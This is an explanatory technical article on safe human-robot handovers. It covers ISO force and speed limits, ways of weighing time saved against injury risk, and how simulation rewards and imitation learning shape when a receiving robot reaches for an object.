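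Here u is the direction of the impact, M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the gripper. M and J both change as the arm moves.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi call ISO's rule conservative, meaning that it usually overestimates the robot's effective mass and so makes the robot slower than necessary. Zanella and colleagues agree that it often does, but add that the true mass can be higher than the estimate in some postures, where the rule would then permit too much speed. In an extreme case, an almost straight arm has a very large effective mass along its length because it can hardly move any further in that direction. The specification advises against contact in such postures, but a robot reaching across a bench to meet someone's hand may end up in one.

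The dispute matters more when the hand is trapped than when it can move. A free hand is so light that the robot's mass has little effect on the permitted speed. Raising the robot's effective mass from 3 to 15 kilograms lowers that speed only from 1.45 to 1.35 metres per second. For a trapped hand and a peak force of 280 newtons, the same change lowers it from 0.59 to 0.26 metres per second.

Measurements by Kirschner and colleagues show the risk of using a more exact effective mass to justify a higher speed. They had a full model for only one of their robot arms. ISO's rule gave that arm an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, while a calculation based on its posture gave 2.9. Using the lower mass raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second, and the peak force at the central position rose from 289 to 413 newtons. The posture-based value may well have been closer to the arm's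 real effective mass, but ISO's higher value had compensated for effects that the collision model leaves out.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it can move faster within the same limit. In a handover to a free hand, reducing the effective mass from 7.5 to 3 kilograms would raise the permitted speed by only 5%. The controller could help more with a trapped hand, but the force there peaks within a small fraction of a second, and the arm acts with its physical mass until the controller responds to the contact. An engineer would need to measure the benefit on a real arm before relying on it.

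### Where the standards stop

The 2016 specification and the 2025 standard apply only to industrial robots. ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is restricted or the public isn't expected to be present, which includes laboratories and warehouses as well as factories. The standard excludes household products, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, and service robots that the public can approach. It would not have covered the Moscow chess robot playing against a child, and it would not cover an arm that takes a mug from someone with ALS at home. The limits are based on pain data from healthy adults, so the narrow scope is at least consistent with the evidence.

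*Physical AI* lists ISO 13482:2014 as the standard for personal-care robots, so a company building a home robot would start there. ISO noted in 2016 that the principles in ISO/TS 15066 could be useful for other kinds of robots. The company might also borrow the hand limits from ISO/TS 15066, but it should lower them for children and frail older people.

The 2025 definition of an industrial robot includes arms fixed to a mobile platform, so a humanoid taking brackets from workers in a factory can fall within the standard. But the standard doesn't cover the hazards of the humanoid's movement around the factory, which is a serious omission for a robot on two legs. A fixed arm can stop and cut its power, but a humanoid that did so might fall on the person in front of it. Even when it stands in one place, it makes small movements to keep its balance, so monitored standstill can't work in quite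 the same way. The person also affects its balance by pushing or pulling on the object during the transfer.

ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, but it was probably still unpublished in autumn 2026. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide prepared for the French publication *Robot Magazine* reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robot safety and found that none had been published. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

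China has moved sooner. Its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend that a robot approach people at no more than 0.5 metres per second, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) in the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily). Many of the other published figures are performance minimums, such as a 90% success rate in grasping rigid objects with one arm. A single limit on walking speed is easy to check, but it does not vary with the robot's mass or what it is carrying. In the worked example, 0.5 metres per second would be acceptable for a blunt impact on a free hand but too fast for a trapped one.

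ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive sets the legal duties for robots until 19 January 2027, and the new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January. Le Fil Robotique notes that the delays to parts of the EU's AI Act don't postpone this date. Hartmann and colleagues describe a table in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 that links the standard's clauses to the old directive's requirements. A company that sells a robot after the changeover should check which of the new regulation's requirements the standard satisfies, especially if the robot walks.

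The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US federal research agency, is still collecting information about humanoid robots at work. It published eight questions on 23 November 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). The questions cover which hazards deserve the most attention and which tests would show how safe the robots are under realistic conditions. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. The notice proposes no rules, so it won't by itself change what employers have to do.

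Robot hands with several fingers are harder to assess than simple grippers. A simple gripper has two jaws that close along a line, so an engineer can find the places where it might catch a finger and measure the force there. The leading robot hands now have about 20 to 22 independently driven joints, according to Pei (2026) in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. A giver's finger could get caught between two robot fingers, under the thumb or against the palm, and these gaps change with every grasp. In a factory, the 140-newton limit and the general requirements for grippers still apply, but the engineer would have to check many different grasps to find the worst place for a finger to get caught. A record of successful grasps would not be enough, since Pei concludes that completing a task does not establish that a hand is ready for use.

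## How to weigh saved seconds against the risk of injury

A robot that reaches for the bracket before it is sure of an offer may save a couple of seconds, or it may trap a finger. An engineer can compare the two by putting both into money. Reaching early then pays only if

p < V / C,

where p is the extra probability of an injury compared with waiting, V is the value of the time saved and C is the cost of the injury. This expected-cost rule is easy to apply, but it can permit more injuries than most people would accept.

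### One injured finger a month

Suppose, for illustration, that reaching early saves 2 seconds, an hour of working time is worth 30 euros and a finger injury costs 500 euros. The 2 seconds are then worth about 1.7 cents, so the break-even probability of injury is 0.0167 / 500, or about 1 in 30,000.

A robot that takes 1,000 objects a day completes 30,000 handovers a month, so at break-even it injures one person a month on average, even though the risk sounds safe for a single handover. In that time it saves nearly 17 hours, worth 500 euros. Under the break-even rule, then, one hurt finger is equivalent to 500 euros' worth of time. Engineers should therefore convert any probability per handover into injuries per year before deciding whether it is small.

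The probability of a pinch is also hard to estimate. Even after 10,000 handovers without one, the true rate could be nine times the break-even rate.

### Who gains the time and who gets hurt

The employer gets most of the benefit from the saved time, but the worker suffers any finger injury. Average costs per injury from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), show how much the answer depends on whose costs the engineer counts. The table applies the expected-cost rule to the 2024/25 figures in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, valuing the 2 seconds saved at an illustrative 30 pounds an hour.

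| Injury | Cost to society | Break-even | Cost to the employer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 days off work | £1,300 | 1 in 78,000 | £150 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 7 or more days off work | £45,600 | 1 in 2.7 million | £7,800 | 1 in 468,000 |

At 1,000 handovers a day, an employer that counted only its own costs would accept a minor injury every nine days. HSE advises that a measure's value to society should not normally be judged by the employer's costs alone.

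The cost to society in one row is also 35 times that in the other, so the result depends heavily on whether the engineer is considering a pinch or a fracture. The figures are averages over all kinds of workplace injury, but a broken finger costs a violinist more than it costs most people. HSE describes the uncertainties as considerable and recommends checking whether the conclusion still holds if the values change.

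Some people object to pricing injuries at all. More than half of the £45,600 is an estimate of lost quality of life, which nobody buys or sells. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* defends such values by arguing that they make decisions more consistent and open, and can justify more spending on safety in some areas as well as less in others. That argument is reasonable for a ministry dividing a budget between road barriers and flood defences, but weaker at a workbench, where the employer could avoid most of the risk by letting the robot wait.

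### Taking something still in use

If the robot pulls the bracket away without hurting anyone, the formula counts no harm, even though the worker lost the part halfway through filing it and had no say in when to give it up. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent in human-robot interaction, gives the example of a robot waiter that must judge when to take a diner's plate. It also discusses whether a robot may presume consent because the person would have agreed if there had been time to ask. Consent affects both what the robot should do and how people judge the act afterwards.

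An engineer could set a price, say 10 cents, on taking a bracket the worker is still using. Because the 2 seconds saved are worth 1.7 cents, the robot would then reach for the bracket whenever the chance that the worker was still using it was below about one in six. If taking the bracket saved more than 12 seconds, the robot could take it even when the worker was certainly using it. A higher price would only move these thresholds. It therefore works better to make consent a condition for taking the bracket than to count its absence as one more cost.

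People take things from each other's benches without asking, and a robot that requested permission for every part would be tiresome. Workers can instead consent in advance, for example by setting aside a tray of parts for the robot. That doesn't give the robot permission to take a bracket from someone's hand. Agreeing to work next to a robot doesn't either, particularly if the alternative was to lose the job.

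### Other rules for the same bracket

Suppose the engineer estimates that reaching early would injure a finger once in 50,000 handovers and that waiting would injure nobody. Under the expected-cost rule, the robot reaches, because each day reaching early saves nearly 17 euros' worth of time and causes injuries with an expected cost of 10 euros.

A hard limit forbids an action however much time it would save. If the robot may never close its gripper on an object the worker hasn't offered, it waits, and the engineer doesn't have to estimate the probability of an injury or put a price on it. The limit has to apply to something the robot can control. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that an autonomous car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Similarly, an arm that had to rule out every possible injury could never work at a shared bench.

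Another option is to cap the probability of harm, which engineers call a chance constraint. With a cap of one injury in a million handovers, the robot waits, because its estimated risk is 20 times the cap. At 1,000 handovers a day and 250 working days a year, this cap would still allow an average of one injury every four years.

A cap on the probability of injury ignores how severe the injury is. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with two options that each have three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first option costs 1, 2 or 3, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion. A robot that looks only at the lowest cost each option has at most a 30% chance of exceeding compares 2 with 1.99 and chooses the second option. An engineer who uses a cap for handovers would need a much stricter one for fractures than for pinches.

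A penalty on the worst cases does take severity into account. One version, conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes, such as the worst one in a thousand. As long as injuries are rarer than α, the condition for reaching early becomes

p < α × V / C.

When α is one in a thousand, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million, so the robot waits. In this example, the penalty has the same effect as treating an injury as a thousand times worse. The engineer's choice of α therefore largely determines whether the robot waits, and the engineer cannot derive the right value from the mathematics.

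Majumdar and Pavone recommend a family of measures that includes this one because they meet basic tests of consistency, such as never rating an option as riskier than another if its loss is never greater. Roboticists often use the average loss plus its variance, which fails this test. An option with equally likely losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.75. Raising the lowest loss from 1 to 2 makes the option worse, but its score improves to 3.44 because the losses are less spread out.

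British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the definition to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, spending a million pounds to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

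In the bracket example, waiting costs 1.7 cents per handover and prevents an expected 1 cent of injury, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis mention a rule of thumb, first put to an inquiry into a nuclear power station in 1987, that a safety measure may cost up to three times its benefit where workers are at risk. By that standard, the robot has to wait. It could reach early only if the probability of injury were below about 1 in 90,000.

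The factor of three is not law. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and inspectors have to judge each case. SHP Online's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal one, and came before the 1974 act that now sets the duty. But HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as an employer's sole argument or as a reason to undermine existing standards. If inspectors regard the ISO force limits as good practice, an employer could not exceed them just to save valuable seconds.

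| Rule | Highest permitted probability of injury | Robot's action at 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 in 30,000 | Reaches |
| Reasonably practicable, with a factor of 3 | 1 in 90,000 | Waits |
| Cap of one in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | Waits |
| Penalty on the worst one in a thousand | 1 in 30 million | Waits |
| No grasp without an offer | None | Waits |

These rules can be combined. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe a common scheme in which risks above one level are unacceptable, risks below a lower level are broadly acceptable, and risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. For handovers, the engineer could set hard limits on force and on grasping an object the person hasn't offered, then use the expected-cost rule only to choose between designs that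 meet those limits.

The limit on grasping is less firm than it looks. The robot can measure force directly, but it can only estimate whether the worker is offering the object, so any threshold for accepting an offer lets some mistakes through. The engineer still has to decide how much certainty to require before the robot grasps, and having the robot wait a little longer is one way to increase it.

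### What another half second is worth

Suppose the worker is holding the bracket still and the robot estimates a 10% chance that the worker is not offering it. Reaching for a bracket that the worker is still using injures a finger once in 2,000 times. At 500 euros per injury, each mistaken reach costs 25 cents on average, so reaching now has an expected injury cost of 10% of that, or 2.5 cents.

The robot could watch for another half second, which costs 0.4 cents of time. Suppose that 80% of workers who are still using the bracket would go back to filing or look at the file during that time, and that no worker offering it would. Of every 100 cases, the 90 offers and 2 of the 10 non-offers would then remain. The chance that the worker is not offering the bracket would fall from 10% to 2.2%, and the probability of injury from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92,000. The expected cost, including the delay,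 would be about 0.9 cents, and the reduction in expected injury cost would be several times the cost of the delay.

The next half second is worth less. Only about 0.5 cents of expected injury cost remains, and the workers still holding the bracket in use are probably absorbed in inspecting it, so fewer of them will give themselves away. If half of them did, the robot would save less than 0.3 cents for a delay that costs 0.4. In general, it should keep watching only while

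q × P × L > c,

where P is the chance that the bracket is not on offer, L is the average cost of a mistaken reach, q is the share of mistakes that the next look would prevent and c is the cost of the delay.

The more an injury costs, the longer the robot should watch. At 5,000 euros per injury and the same detection rates, watching would be worthwhile for 2 seconds in total. Limiting injuries to one in a million handovers would require 2.5 seconds of watching, whether or not the extra time was worth its cost. These calculations assume that each look provides new information. If the worker stares at an edge without moving, the robot learns little by continuing to watch and would do better to ask.

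A robot could plausibly learn something useful by watching the worker for half a second. *Towards Intention Prediction for Handheld Robots* (2018) cites research showing that people often look at an object about 0.6 seconds before they handle it. A worker who is about to pick up the file again may therefore glance at it while the hand holding the bracket is motionless.

A better sensor can shorten the wait. He, Zhang and Stienen (2025), in *Gaze-Guided 3D Hand Motion Prediction for Detecting Intent in Egocentric Grasping Tasks*, found that gaze data improved predictions of hand movement most when their program had only a few video frames to work from. Their pilot study involved healthy people reaching for objects, so it doesn't show how much time gaze data would save in a handover.

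### When waiting does harm

Waiting also carries risk, so p in the expected-cost rule is the risk of reaching early minus the risk of waiting. If waiting is more dangerous, p is negative and reaching early is the better choice under the rule.

Holding out a heavy part strains the arm. A 2-kilogram part held 60 centimetres from the shoulder adds a load of about 12 newton-metres to the joint, or half that at 30 centimetres. The robot should therefore do most of its checks before the person stretches out an arm. Once the offer is clear, further checks add little information and keep the person holding the weight longer.

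Saved seconds are worth more when a task is urgent. Suppose someone is holding a hot pan, and taking it 2 seconds sooner would prevent a burn in one case out of a hundred. At 500 euros per burn, those seconds are worth 5 euros, or 300 times their value at the hourly wage, and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 100. But a person who wants to get rid of a hot pan will usually offer it in an obvious way. This is a reason for the robot to recognise offers quickly and approach without delay, but not to take a pan that someone is still cooking with.

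A slow robot may also lead people to reach in before it has finished, as the boy at the Moscow chess tournament reportedly did. A worker who can't tell whether the arm has detected the bracket may push the bracket into the gripper just as it starts to close. It would help to signal with a light or chime that the robot is waiting, and to stop the gripper whenever a hand comes near without offering an object. Stopping the arm won't prevent every collision, because a person can still run into it, as Zanella and colleagues point out.

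There is much less data on these risks than on pain. An engineer who wants to shorten the wait for safety reasons should first record how often people at that bench tire, push or reach in.

### What safety limits cost in production

Two extra seconds in each of 1,000 handovers add up to 33 minutes, or 7% of an eight-hour shift. The factory loses that much output only if the robot is the slowest part of the process. If the worker is still filing the next bracket when the arm returns, the delay does not reduce output.

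Most measurements of lost production concern robots that slow down or stop near people, not robots that wait for an offer. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded the movements of workers and a soldering robot while it produced ten motors, then replayed the recordings with different safety systems. They estimated that stopping whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table lengthened production by 23% compared with running without interruptions. A stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11%, and a learned monitor that tracked people in three dimensions added 9%. If these two systems protect people as well as the 20-centimetre rule, more than half of the delay under that rule was unnecessary. The researchers did not certify the learned monitor for safety, so whether it protects people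 equally well remains to be shown.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells from Operator Occupancy*, reduced such losses in two working factory cells. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts, and a program replayed their paths against different sizes of stop zone. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep stopping it. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move slowly enough to brake in time. The program chose the zone with the lowest value of

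c_s × λ + c_p × (1 − v / v_nom),

where λ is how often people would trigger a stop, c_s is the time lost per stop, v / v_nom is the permitted speed as a share of normal speed and c_p is the cost of running slowly.

In one cell, the proposed protective distance was 1.44 metres, down from 1.74. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The formula doesn't include a price for injuries because the program only evaluates zones that meet the required separation distance. Engineers can therefore weigh time without trading it against injuries.

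The 9% comes from only two companies, and their confidentiality agreements kept the full data private. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit more companies. Companies were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed inspection, since any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey in which 75% of German robot integrators said that safety standards limit performance. The survey is good evidence of frustration, but it doesn't measure how much the standards reduce production.

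A robot can lose less time by slowing down than by stopping. In *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm repeated a simple task while a person reached in to swap an object. It moved at up to 1 metre per second when nobody was near and at 0.42 metres per second under force limiting. The arm finished soonest when it slowed down for hands and arms and stopped only if the person's head came too close. A receiving robot could do the same and reserve full speed for movements well away from the worker.

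Most of the delay in working with a robot can come from something other than its safety limits. In *Benchmarking human-robot collaborative assembly tasks* (2024), people took about 120 seconds to assemble a product by hand and 205 seconds with a robot's help. The robot's speed limits contributed, but most of the difference came from the slow movements it needed to line up screws. In other settings, collaboration saves time despite the limits, and Zanella and colleagues cite reductions in cycle time of up to 50% compared with all-human work. An engineer should find out what causes the delay before removing a half-second wait that protects someone's hand.

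One robot-hand experiment measured the trade-off between performance and safety unusually directly. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to turn and shift objects between its fingers. They added a safety filter, a separate program that corrects the hand's movements to keep it from dropping things. One setting controls how strongly the filter intervenes, so an engineer can change the balance without retraining the hand.

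At the chosen setting, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, but the share of target positions that the hand reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. That is 44 more missed targets for 12 fewer drops, so the filter is worth using if a drop is at least four times as bad as a missed target. For each drop prevented, the hand missed about six more targets with a rubber duck and fewer than two more with a wineglass, although the counts for single objects are very small.

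The experiment measured dropped objects, not injuries, and no person was holding the objects when the robot hand gripped them. Its exchange rate therefore can't be used to decide how many seconds a factory should give up to prevent a trapped finger. A filter trained only to keep hold of an object might make a handover more dangerous, because a gripper that has caught a finger needs to let go.

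## What training teaches a robot about timing

Engineers train a receiving policy in one of two ways. In imitation learning, they record what the robot's sensors measured and how a demonstrator moved the arm, then adjust the network until it produces similar movements in similar situations. If the demonstrator always waited for the worker to finish filing, the policy may learn to wait too. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out movements, usually in simulation, and receives a reward when they succeed. It learns whatever timing earns the most reward, whether or not the engineers thought about timing when they chose the reward.

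### A simulated giver who always lets go

A policy that learns by trial and error makes many bad attempts first, so researchers usually start with a simulated giver. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that later studies also use for training. It simulates a table, a robot arm with a two-finger gripper and a human hand. The simulation replays 1,000 recordings in which one of ten people picks up one of 20 objects and holds it out to an imagined partner. The hand never reacts to the robot, and it stays where it is once the recording ends, after just under 3 seconds.

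In the benchmark, an attempt succeeds when the gripper brings the object to a region in front of the arm. It fails if any part of the robot touches any part of the hand, however lightly, if the object falls, or if 13 seconds pass.

Under these rules, a policy learns strict limits on contact but little about waiting. The simulated hand lets go once both gripper fingers have touched the object for 0.1 seconds, whereas people take about half a second over the physical handover. The policy therefore never has to find out whether the giver is still holding on. Every recording also ends in an offer, so the policy never sees someone lift an object to inspect it and then keep it, and an arm that stays still for 13 seconds always fails.

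Chao and colleagues tested the value of a short wait. They took a policy trained to grasp stationary objects and ran it on 144 recordings, once with the arm held still until the hand stopped and once without this wait.

| Version | Success | Touched the hand | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until the hand stops | 50.0% | 4.9% | 7.3 s |
| Moves at once | 36.8% | 9.0% | 4.8 s |

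The contact rates correspond to 7 and 13 touches, a difference that could be due to chance. But the waiting version also touched the hand less often in the benchmark's three other test sets.

Real givers are more helpful than simulated ones. The NVIDIA system for arbitrary objects succeeded in about 65% of attempts in simulation and 82% with people. Chao and colleagues explain that people adjust the object's position when a grasp is about to fail. A person can also pull their fingers away, so the simulated contact rates are probably not a good estimate of how often a gripper would touch a real hand.

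### What a reward says about waiting

In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023), Christen, Hilliges and colleagues trained a policy in HandoverSim with a reward of 1 for a completed handover and 0 for anything else. The policy therefore received the same reward for touching the hand as for dropping the object.

Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value at each step of a simulation that runs at 30 steps a second. A reward that comes 2.5 seconds later is worth 53% less. With the success rates in the table, moving at once would earn 0.37 on average, and waiting would earn 0.24. Training would therefore favour the version that moves at once, even though it touched the hand nearly twice as often.

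The engineer can correct this by subtracting a penalty for each touch. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice once the penalty is about twice the reward for a success. If the penalty is more than about ten times the reward, the arm does best by never reaching for anything.

Constrained training avoids having to guess the right penalty. The engineer sets a cap d on the average number of touches per attempt, and the program adjusts the penalty k during training:

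k ← max(0, k + η × (c − d)),

where c is the measured rate of touches and η controls the size of each adjustment. With a cap of 1%, the penalty keeps rising while the policy touches the hand in 5% of attempts, and falls again once the rate drops below 1%. The cap applies only to the average over simulated attempts, and 1% would still mean ten touches a day for a robot that takes 1,000 objects. It also covers only what the engineer counts. If the program counts touches and nothing else, the policy can pull a bracket away from someone who is still filing it without paying any penalty, as long as the gripper misses the fingers.

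### Learned waiting and programmed waiting

Christen and colleagues trained their policy in two stages. In the first, the robot moved only after the simulated hand had stopped, and it learned partly by copying a motion planner. In the second, the robot and hand moved at the same time, and a frozen copy of the first policy kept the new one from straying too far from the behavior already learned. The finished policy tended to follow the hand and grasp the object once the hand had stopped. It succeeded in 75% of attempts when it had to wait for the hand to stop and in 69% when it could move from the start. It touched the hand in about 9% of attempts in both cases.

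A separate network estimated the probability that a grasp would succeed, and when the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the gripper closed in without further correction. *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) describes a policy that also outputs a grasp probability at every step, which sets the timing of the handover. These probabilities measure how well the gripper could hold the object, not whether the person wants to give it up.

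Some of the waiting was programmed rather than learned. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *GenH2R* that the published code kept the arm still for the first 1.5 seconds, about half the time the simulated giver needs to present the object. Without this pause, success in the test where the robot could move from the start fell from 69% to 26%. Their rerun also did worse in the test where the robot had to wait anyway, at 64% instead of 75%, so the pause probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

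Wang and colleagues built a much larger simulation, with a million computer-generated hand movements and 3,266 objects. The movements last 8 seconds, and some imitate a person who hesitates before handing something over. They trained their policy to imitate a planner that had access to the near future of the simulation. In trials with six people and a real arm, the policy succeeded 90% of the time when people moved simply, compared with 57% for the earlier policy, and 70% of the time when they made long, quick movements, compared with 33%.

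The simulated hand stops as soon as the gripper comes close. This teaches the robot that moving in on a hesitating giver makes the giver hold still, which is a bad lesson for a robot at a workbench.

Their preferred score also counts against waiting. It works out at

score = success rate × (1 − average time / 13 seconds).

In the test where the robot had to wait for the hand to stop, the new policy succeeded 87% of the time, took 8.8 seconds, and scored 28.0. The earlier policy succeeded 75% of the time, took 7.7 seconds, and scored 30.4. Choosing by score alone would therefore mean picking the policy that failed nearly twice as often. *MobileH2R* (2025) extends the approach to robots that drive up to a person, using simulated whole-body movements and automatically generated demonstrations designed to be safe.

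### A robot that learned one partner's timing

Instead of replaying recordings of a giver, researchers can use self-play, in which one policy controls the robot, another controls the giver, and both learn by practising together. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study of this method with no human participants. A simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, stood in a fixed place and received a half-kilogram parcel from a simulated hand. The robot's policy used exact positions and forces instead of camera images.

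The researchers counted a handover as a success only if the robot ended up holding the parcel alone for half a second. The contact force between the robot and the giver's hand also had to stay at or below 20 newtons, and the parcel had to go unsupported for no more than a tenth of a second and slip no more than 3 centimetres in the robot's grasp.

Two robot-partner pairs trained from different random starting points. The robots succeeded in 95% and 90% of handovers with their training partners, but both succeeded in only 31% with scripted givers they had not encountered in training.

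To find the cause, Khoshnazar and colleagues changed one thing about the giver at a time. Removing its small corrections of position and tilt made almost no difference. Making the robot's own partner start one second late cut success from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. The 87% comes from a repeat of the test that first gave 90%. Making the scripted givers start as early as possible raised success from 31% to 58% and 51%.

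The robot never learned to cope with a late start because of how the giver was rewarded. The giver received the robot's reward minus a few penalties of its own, including one for every moment it kept carrying the parcel. Any delay lowered its reward, so it always started at once, and its hand was fully extended about a second later. The robot learned to reach out immediately and take the parcel while it was still moving, about two-thirds of the way through the giver's reach. The robot also practised with up to eight earlier versions of the giver, but these all had the same timing.

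When its partner was late, the robot in the first run was in effect grabbing at a parcel the partner had barely begun to offer. It met the parcel 30 centimetres from the place of the offer instead of 9, with its hand already 42% closed. It formed a stable grasp in 13% of attempts, compared with 99% when the partner was on time.

The fix was to add a random delay of up to one second at the start of each practice handover. The giver's hand stayed still during the delay, and the robot received no signal that the delay had ended, so it had to watch for the hand to move. The table shows the success rates after 300 further training updates in two runs, one with the delays and one without.

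| Giver | Before | More training, no delays | More training, hidden delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own partner, on time | 95.0% / 87.0% | 97.5% / 91.5% | 95.5% / 93.0% |
| Own partner, 1 second late | 6.0% / 33.5% | 28.0% / 33.5% | 93.5% / 89.0% |
| Unfamiliar scripted givers | 30.5% / 30.5% | 35.0% / 41.0% | 80.5% / 80.0% |

Further training without delays helped only a little, so the delays account for most of the improvement. Adding delays worked about as well when the giver's policy stayed frozen, so an engineer could repair an existing robot without retraining its partner. With givers who started later than any delay in training, the robots' success rate also rose, from 24% to 77% in one run and from 11% to 56% in the other.

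Hard contacts became rarer too. Across a varied set of unfamiliar givers, the share of handovers with more than 20 newtons of force between the robot and the giver's hand fell from 10.7% to 1.9% in one run and from 7.9% to 2.5% in the other. The researchers hadn't changed the reward's penalty for contact. Evidently, that penalty had taught the robots to avoid the hand of a partner whose timing they knew, but they were worse at avoiding other people's hands. An engineer who relies on penalties should therefore vary the simulated people as well.

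### The giver who won't be pulled

Every version of the robot succeeded less than 5% of the time with one kind of scripted giver, in both runs and with or without the delays. This giver lets go only when the robot carries enough of the weight and holds still, and it withdraws for good if the parcel moves more than 3 centimetres before then.

Khoshnazar and colleagues added hidden rules for when the giver lets go. In some practice handovers, the giver released the parcel only after the robot had held still for 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. The robots learned to meet this condition in 79% and 88% of handovers. But they still pulled before holding still, so the giver who withdraws was gone by the time they stopped.

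The mix of practice partners may have encouraged that first pull. Under another of the hidden rules, the giver let go only after the robot had drawn the parcel 3 to 6 centimetres away, and the robot couldn't tell in advance which rule applied. It had to pull with that partner, and pulling did little harm with the partner who wanted stillness, because that partner never withdrew. If this explains the pull, adding a partner who does withdraw would make pulling risky, though the robot would then need some other way to recognise a giver who expects a pull.

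The worker who is still holding the bracket resembles the giver who withdraws, except that a real worker's hand may get caught between the gripper and the burr. The delays in the study were also very short, so the robot learned to cope with an offer that comes a second late. A worker may keep filing for minutes or never offer the bracket at all.

### Choosing the simulated person

The simulated giver used in training and testing affects both what a policy learns and how well it appears to perform. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compared six models of a giver's hand movements, based on recordings of people handing each other objects. Two models generated smooth paths from formulas, and one learned its movement patterns from the recordings. The other three were neural networks that also reacted to the receiver's hand. The researchers trained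 a receiving policy with each model and then tested every policy against new versions of all six.

Training with a giver that moves like a person does not guarantee a good policy. The model that learned movement patterns from the recordings looked among the most human and did well on several standard measures of similarity, but the policy trained with it had the lowest average score of the six. This model ranked best on one common measure, the Fréchet distance, in all 14 of the ways the researchers calculated it. Choosing a partner by another measure, density, gave a good one every time in the handover task but often failed in a driving task from the same study.

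These results are more informative about reaching than about waiting. Jiang and colleagues reduced both hands to single points and rewarded the robot for getting closer to the giver's hand and reaching it. Every recorded movement was part of a real handover, so a policy that grabbed at any hand it saw would have lost no reward. The results do show that an engineer can't choose a training partner by realism alone and has to test the resulting policy.

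For a robot at a bench, the most important partner missing from training is a person who keeps the object. Adding one would be easier in simulation than in a factory, because the engineer decides what the simulated person intends. The program could then penalise every grasp made without an offer, even when the gripper touches nobody. In constrained training, the engineer could set one limit on these grasps and another on contacts with people.

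### How copying a patient person can go wrong

A robot trained by imitation can learn to start too early even when every demonstrator waited. Xu and colleagues traced this fault in vision-language-action models they trained for assembly work with a person. The model uses each set of camera images to plan the next 16 movements, which took 1.6 seconds in the demonstrations. The arm carries out some of these movements before the model receives new images.

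Suppose a demonstrator waits 10 seconds for a person to get ready and then moves the arm. At ten recordings a second, that gives 100 images of a person who isn't ready. If each image is paired with a plan of the next 16 steps, the last 15 plans already include the start of the handover. The model therefore learns that such a scene is sometimes followed by movement, which Xu and colleagues call action leakage. Carrying out fewer steps of each plan reduces the problem but makes the arm move less smoothly. Only 3 of the 100 plans contain movement in their first four steps, compared with 11 in their first twelve.

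Their alternative was to find the places where the arm had waited in the demonstrations. When the arm is near one of them, the program generates 16 possible plans, favours those that stay close to the waiting place and pulls the arm back towards it. In a test with a person who sat still for five minutes, the uncorrected robot, carrying out 12 movements at a time, started too early 7 times on average, while the corrected robot never did. Each version had only two trials, so the exact rates are very uncertain. The correction slowed the robot's reaction to a real signal slightly, from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

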